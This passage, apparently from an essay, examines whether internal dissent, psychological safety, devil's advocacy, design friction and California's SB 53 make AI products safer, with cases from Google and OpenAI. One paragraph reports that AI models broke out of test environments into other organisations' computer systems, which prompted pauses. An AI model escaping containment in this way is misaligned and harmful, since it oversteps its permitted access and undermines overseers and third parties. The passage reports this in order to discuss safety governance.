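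This fits badly with Powell and Kleiner's explanation of how warnings disappear. If Marks is right, nobody filtered out the warning, since the people at the top took it more seriously than those below them. Hubinger and Marks were also willing to say so in public, which suggests more psychological safety than Gebru had at Google. Yet the company kept building because its staff feared what its rivals would do if it stopped. More argument inside one company cannot remove that fear. The official whom Powell and Kleiner want in the room might help if that official could slow the rivals down as well.

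Executives at both companies have disputed the idea that safety and capability inherently conflict. According to Nolan, they argue that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, although the consequences can be worse when they do not.

Both companies also paused some of their work that summer, after their models broke out of test environments and into other organisations' computer systems. Huamani describes a pause in some evaluations while the companies added monitoring and safeguards. Nolan describes steps to pause training, and attributes them partly to growing concern among staff. In July, more than 1,300 staff from several leading laboratories had signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. It is hard to tell how much the letter contributed, because the break-ins alone gave both companies a strong reason to stop and investigate.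 The pause was limited, since OpenAI began training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August.

Coxon's resignation came too late to have caused those pauses. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) notes that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the days after his post. He may have made it easier for them to speak publicly, but they were also responding to the same incidents that had alarmed him. Their call for everyone to slow down also does not commit any one company to doing so.

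David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned soon afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his view that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method he considers too dangerous for more capable systems. Robinson wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power stations, which use slow planning and several layers of backup so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. His argument is close to Kleiner's about pace. OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its monitoring of models in use, and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

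In the same week, OpenAI shelved the launch of a new version of its Astra model. This is the clearest example in these disputes of a company holding back a product, but Constantin attributes the decision to the model's failure in OpenAI's own safety tests, not to Robinson's protest. The people who designed and ran those tests presumably stopped the launch without having to resign.

### Disputes that never become public

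Some of the best evidence that disagreement can improve a product comes from Gebru and Mitchell's team before the quarrel over the paper. Gmail's feature for suggesting short replies to emails tended to refer to engineers as men. A member of the team had a quiet talk with an engineer on the project, other conversations followed, and Google removed gendered pronouns from the suggestions.

The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face-recognition service. Microsoft and Amazon were selling services that customers could use for almost anything, including police work. Google's version recognised only public figures, and the company offered it only to media customers it had vetted, giving up potential revenue to competitors. This is much closer to what Powell and Kleiner hope for than a resignation, because people who cared about the effects on outsiders changed what the company sold.

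Such successes were not routine. Mitchell told Simonite that people at Google often seemed to appreciate what she said, "and then nothing happened". She sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself because the company did not regularly assign engineers to the work. Simonite reports no measurement of how much harm the successful changes prevented. Readers know about these changes largely because a journalist investigated the team after its leaders lost their jobs.

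A hypothetical example shows how misleading the public record can be. At each of three companies, 100 employees each notice a different safety problem. The first company resolves 90 of the problems and the second resolves 10. Newspapers report one of every ten unresolved disputes at these two companies, so the public hears of one at the first and nine at the second. It hears of none at the third, where everyone is too frightened to say anything. A newspaper reader would conclude that the third company was the safest and that employees who object always lose, even though they won 90% of the time at the first company.

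The public cases are still useful evidence. One well-documented case is enough to prove that an AI company has dismissed a critic or used a contract to keep former staff quiet, and the interview studies suggest that fear of such treatment extends beyond a few famous people. But a dissenter can be brave and badly treated and still be wrong about the product. Reporters are also less likely to return to a warning that came to nothing, so the public record probably makes dissenters look more accurate than they are.

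To find out whether listening to internal objections makes products safer, a researcher would need to compare the harm that followed when managers accepted similar objections and when they rejected them. The objections would have to be on record before anyone knew the outcome, since hindsight makes some warnings look wiser than they were. Companies could collect much of this evidence from their own launch reviews, but outsiders rarely see those.

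## Whether the recommended practices work

Most of the evidence about Powell and Kleiner's practices comes from factories, hospitals and laboratories, not from AI companies. Their advice is fairly general, and other people have supplied much of the detail. Managers were appointing devil's advocates long before their book, researchers designed the pauses that make users check an AI system's answers, and legislators wrote the protections for whistleblowers.

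### Making it safe to speak

Most research on psychological safety builds on *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (Edmondson, 1999), a study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company. A summary of the same title on Psych Safety, a practitioners' website, describes the company as an office furniture maker with about 5,000 employees. Edmondson surveyed 427 team members about how safe they felt taking risks with one another and how often their team learned by asking for help, admitting errors and trying things out. Two or three managers from outside each team also rated its learning and performance.

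Psychological safety accounted for 63 per cent of the variation in how much teams said they learned, and 35 per cent of the variation in the outside managers' ratings. The managers' ratings are the better test because people who are happy with their team may give it high marks for everything. Teams that learned more also performed better. Once Edmondson took psychological safety (how people expected their colleagues to react) into account, a team's confidence in its own ability explained little more of the variation in learning.

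She also observed and interviewed some of the teams. Members of a furniture-staining team thanked anyone who pointed out drips on a finished part. In the past, they had responded by looking for a fault to hold against that person. In a publications team with much lower psychological safety, a member said the leader did not want to know when things went badly.

Edmondson's study covered one company at one time, and she cautioned that it could not establish causes. People may feel safer because their team is doing well. In her endorsement of Powell and Kleiner's book, she called their answers "complex and profound", but she was praising the book as a whole, and her research did not test their principle.

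Later studies found a similar pattern. *Psychological Safety: A Meta-Analytic Review and Extension* (Frazier et al., 2017) combined 136 samples. Across teams, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.52 with learning and 0.29 with performance, after adjustment for measurement error. At a correlation of 0.29, about 59 of every 100 teams with above-median safety would also perform above the median. Performance is considerably more strongly related to psychological safety than to diversity.

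For individual employees, psychological safety had a correlation of 0.40 with performance ratings but only 0.07 with objective measures of performance. Frazier and colleagues found no such gap for teams. Capezio, Barends and colleagues reviewed 89 studies for the CIPD, a professional body for human resources, in *Psychological safety* (2024). They judged the studies' overall quality "rather low" because most had surveyed people only once. Two of the surveys, on a subject close to Powell and Kleiner's concern, found correlations of about 0.37 between psychological safety and internal whistleblowing.

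*Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomised trial of whether a company can deliberately create psychological safety, involving about 1,000 teams at the drug company Novartis and its Sandoz division. For six weeks, some managers received emails encouraging them to hold regular one-to-one meetings about each employee's needs and hopes. Other managers received emails encouraging regular one-to-one meetings about obstacles to the employee's work. A control group heard only that the company was studying meeting habits.

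Meetings about personal needs raised psychological safety by 1.82 points, or 2.2 per cent. Meetings about obstacles had a smaller effect that could have been due to chance. Emails are cheap and managers could ignore them, so even a small gain is encouraging. In a 2025 revision, Castro and colleagues add that the programme led employees to rate their teams as more innovative. However, the 2022 version found that employees did not feel freer to speak their minds in the organisation as a whole. An engineer who trusts her manager may still be afraid to oppose a vice president's launch, and the disputes at Google and OpenAI were mostly of this kind.

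Hospitals are a closer comparison for AI safety because their mistakes hurt people outside the team. *Psychological safety and patient safety* (Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues, 2025) found only nine studies that compared psychological safety with objective measures such as infections, reported errors and the use of checklists. Five found a significant relationship, but the results were too mixed for a clear conclusion. In psychiatric units, for example, staff with less psychological safety used physical restraints more, while staff with more psychological safety used seclusion more.

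Part of the difficulty is that more error reports can mean either more errors or more willingness to report them. Suppose one ward makes 20 errors and reports 18, while another makes 40 and reports 10. The first ward is safer, but its record looks worse. An AI company that rewards teams for having few reported incidents would therefore also reward teams that don't report them. Montgomery and colleagues suggest that psychological safety helps less when nobody acts on the reports, which may be why feeling safe does not always lead people to file them. In one radiation oncology department, physicians felt the safest of any profession but used the reporting system less than colleagues who felt less safe.

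### Appointed objectors and sincere ones

Powell and Kleiner want meetings to include people who actually have different priorities. A manager whose staff all agree could instead ask one of them to play devil's advocate, which seems easier because it doesn't require hiring anyone or upsetting the team. Experiments by Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, suggest that the difference between real and assigned disagreement matters.

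Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) includes her account of an experiment in which groups of four decided how much compensation an injured person should get. Participants sat behind partitions and communicated by computer, so the researchers could replace the other members' messages with a script. Each participant favoured a low sum and learned that two others agreed. In some groups the fourth member also agreed. In others the fourth member argued for a high sum, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both kinds of dissenter used exactly the same words.

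Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held. The devil's advocate exercise had therefore made participants surer of themselves.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, found that groups with a sincere dissenter produced more solutions to a management problem, and more creative ones, than groups with any kind of devil's advocate. To test whether people ignored the advocate because they assumed she was pretending, they told some groups that she really believed what she had been asked to argue, but this made no difference. Nemeth's explanation is that people don't engage with a devil's advocate as they would with an opponent, because they can't persuade her to give up an assigned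 role.

These participants read scripted messages, and the researchers measured their thoughts and ideas but not whether they made better decisions. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied groups in a setting closer to a real meeting. They put 201 employees and managers into groups of three, some unanimous and some divided about which option was best. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did.

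An appointed objector can still be better than none. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, cite earlier research in which groups with a devil's advocate outperformed groups that relied on expert advice without built-in conflict. Appointed and genuine dissent may also work together. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, had groups divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. Groups were less inclined to stick with a losing choice when their members had started with different opinions and one also played devil's advocate.

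A company could apply this by asking everyone for a written opinion before a meeting. Anyone who disagrees can then argue her own case, and if nobody disagrees, the company can look outside the team for someone who does. Nemeth's doubts apply less to red teams, the testers AI companies pay to attack their systems. A tester who gets a chatbot to explain how to make a poison can show her colleagues the transcript, which is equally alarming whether or not she believes the product is dangerous.

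Sincere dissent also needs listeners who are willing to change their minds. A company can invite a claimants' advocate to a meeting and then release the program it had always intended to release. Nemeth describes how the Catholic Church asked Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant. Nemeth suspects that he made the Church examine the evidence more carefully, but an outsider could hardly tell whether the hearing had that effect or was held for show.

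Powell thought many companies' ethical codes were greenwashing, so she knows that companies can adopt such practices for show. Her advice to consult communities helps if developers do it early, while the system is still easy to change. But it doesn't give communities a way to find out whether the developers listened. A company could show them by publishing each objection with what it changed in response, or its reason for changing nothing.

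### Making users stop and think

Renée Richardson Gosline, who teaches at the MIT Sloan School of Management, has helped turn the case against frictionless design into specific advice. She distinguishes friction that helps customers make a decision from friction that traps them, such as a subscription that is easy to start and hard to cancel. The school's summary of her work recommends "acts of inconvenience", such as asking whether a company should use AI for a task at all.

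Gosline, Zhang and colleagues tested a milder inconvenience in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (2024). Employees of the consulting firm Accenture wrote summaries using text from a language model. Some saw plain text, and others saw coloured highlighting flagging possible errors and omissions. People with highlighting caught more of both. Moderate highlighting did not make the task significantly longer, but the fullest version slowed people down.

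The highlighting told people where to look, so this experiment does not show that slowing down is enough. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested friction that gave people no extra information. Its 199 participants made decisions about nutrition with advice from a simulated AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some had to request the advice, make their own decision before seeing it, or wait 30 seconds for it. People in these three conditions accepted wrong advice less often than people who received the advice immediately with an explanation.

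The participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that did most to prevent this mistake. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to remove the most effective friction. The benefit was also greater for people who enjoy thinking hard, so a pause may help least the users who most need it.

As AI systems improve, each pause is less likely to help the user catch an error. If a system is wrong once in every four answers, a 30-second pause before each answer adds up to two minutes of waiting for each error the user has a chance to notice. If it is wrong once in 100 answers, the wait is 50 minutes. That may be reasonable for drug doses but far too long for film recommendations, so designers need to know which errors would do serious harm. The user must also be able to recognise the error, which the PAK'nSAVE customers might not have been able to do.

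In the invented benefits case, caseworkers could read each claimant's file and reach their own view before seeing why the program had flagged it. If this lengthened each review from an hour to 70 minutes, the agency could review about 1,290 files a year instead of 1,500. Around 200 of the 1,490 people flagged would have to wait until the following year. Payments continue during the review, so those people would lose less than under the original plan, but the agency would take longer to stop some of the fraud.

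Imperial College London's *Why making AI too easy to use is a risk for business* gives another reason to make AI slightly harder to use: teams converge on a few approaches when everyone relies on it. It acknowledges that a company that limits AI gives up some savings and efficiency. These experiments involved individual users, however, and Kleiner's claim about pace also covers the much larger decision to release a product. They do not show whether three more months of argument would make a model safer.

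A three-month delay also gives a less careful rival time to take the market, which could leave the public worse off if the rival's product is more dangerous. Powell responds to the general complaint about cost by saying that consultation produces better technology, but better technology helps a company only if customers can recognise it and are willing to wait for it. Kleiner's view that companies cannot be left entirely to govern themselves is more useful here, because a law can make every competitor wait. Neither seems to have explained what a careful company should do until such a law exists.

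### Legal protection and the power to stop a release

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, protects some dissenters but does not require anyone to wait. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They may not punish certain employees for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the act, or use a contract to prevent such a report. Employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

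Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an anonymous channel for reports, update the person who made each report monthly on the investigation, and tell their directors and officers about reports at least every quarter. These requirements meet some of the demands in the 2024 open letter from AI company staff. They also address the filtering of warnings that Powell and Kleiner describe, because a middle manager cannot leave a report out of the slides.

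However, the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and many of the engineers who build the models. A catastrophic danger is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The act also does not protect someone who goes to a journalist, a last resort that the open letter had wanted protected.

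This act would not have protected the contractor who found predatory behaviour towards minors. It probably would not have protected Gebru either, because her paper was not about catastrophes on this scale. It would not cover an engineer on the hypothetical benefits program, which is far too small. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be illegal, but an AI system can do a good deal of harm that is not illegal.

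The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later. Several of these companies already had safety teams, and OpenAI dissolved one in 2024 after its leaders resigned. A promise to have a team therefore means little without assurances about its budget, access to senior executives, and power to delay a release.

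Powell and Kleiner say little about that power. Their principle of holding stakeholders accountable determines who answers for harm, and people who expect to answer for it may well be more careful. But this accountability comes after the decision. Outside auditors are harder to dismiss than employees, though a company that pays its auditor and can ignore the findings keeps most of the control.

One solution is to agree in advance on which results would stop a release. OpenAI's tests of Astra seem to have worked this way. The benefits agency could likewise require in its contract that the program not start if it flags more people than the caseworkers can review in a year. That clause would have stopped the original version even if the sales director had outranked everyone else involved. Such a rule works only for harms that somebody has foreseen. For unforeseen harms, the company would have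 to give at least one person who is not responsible for sales the authority to stop a release.
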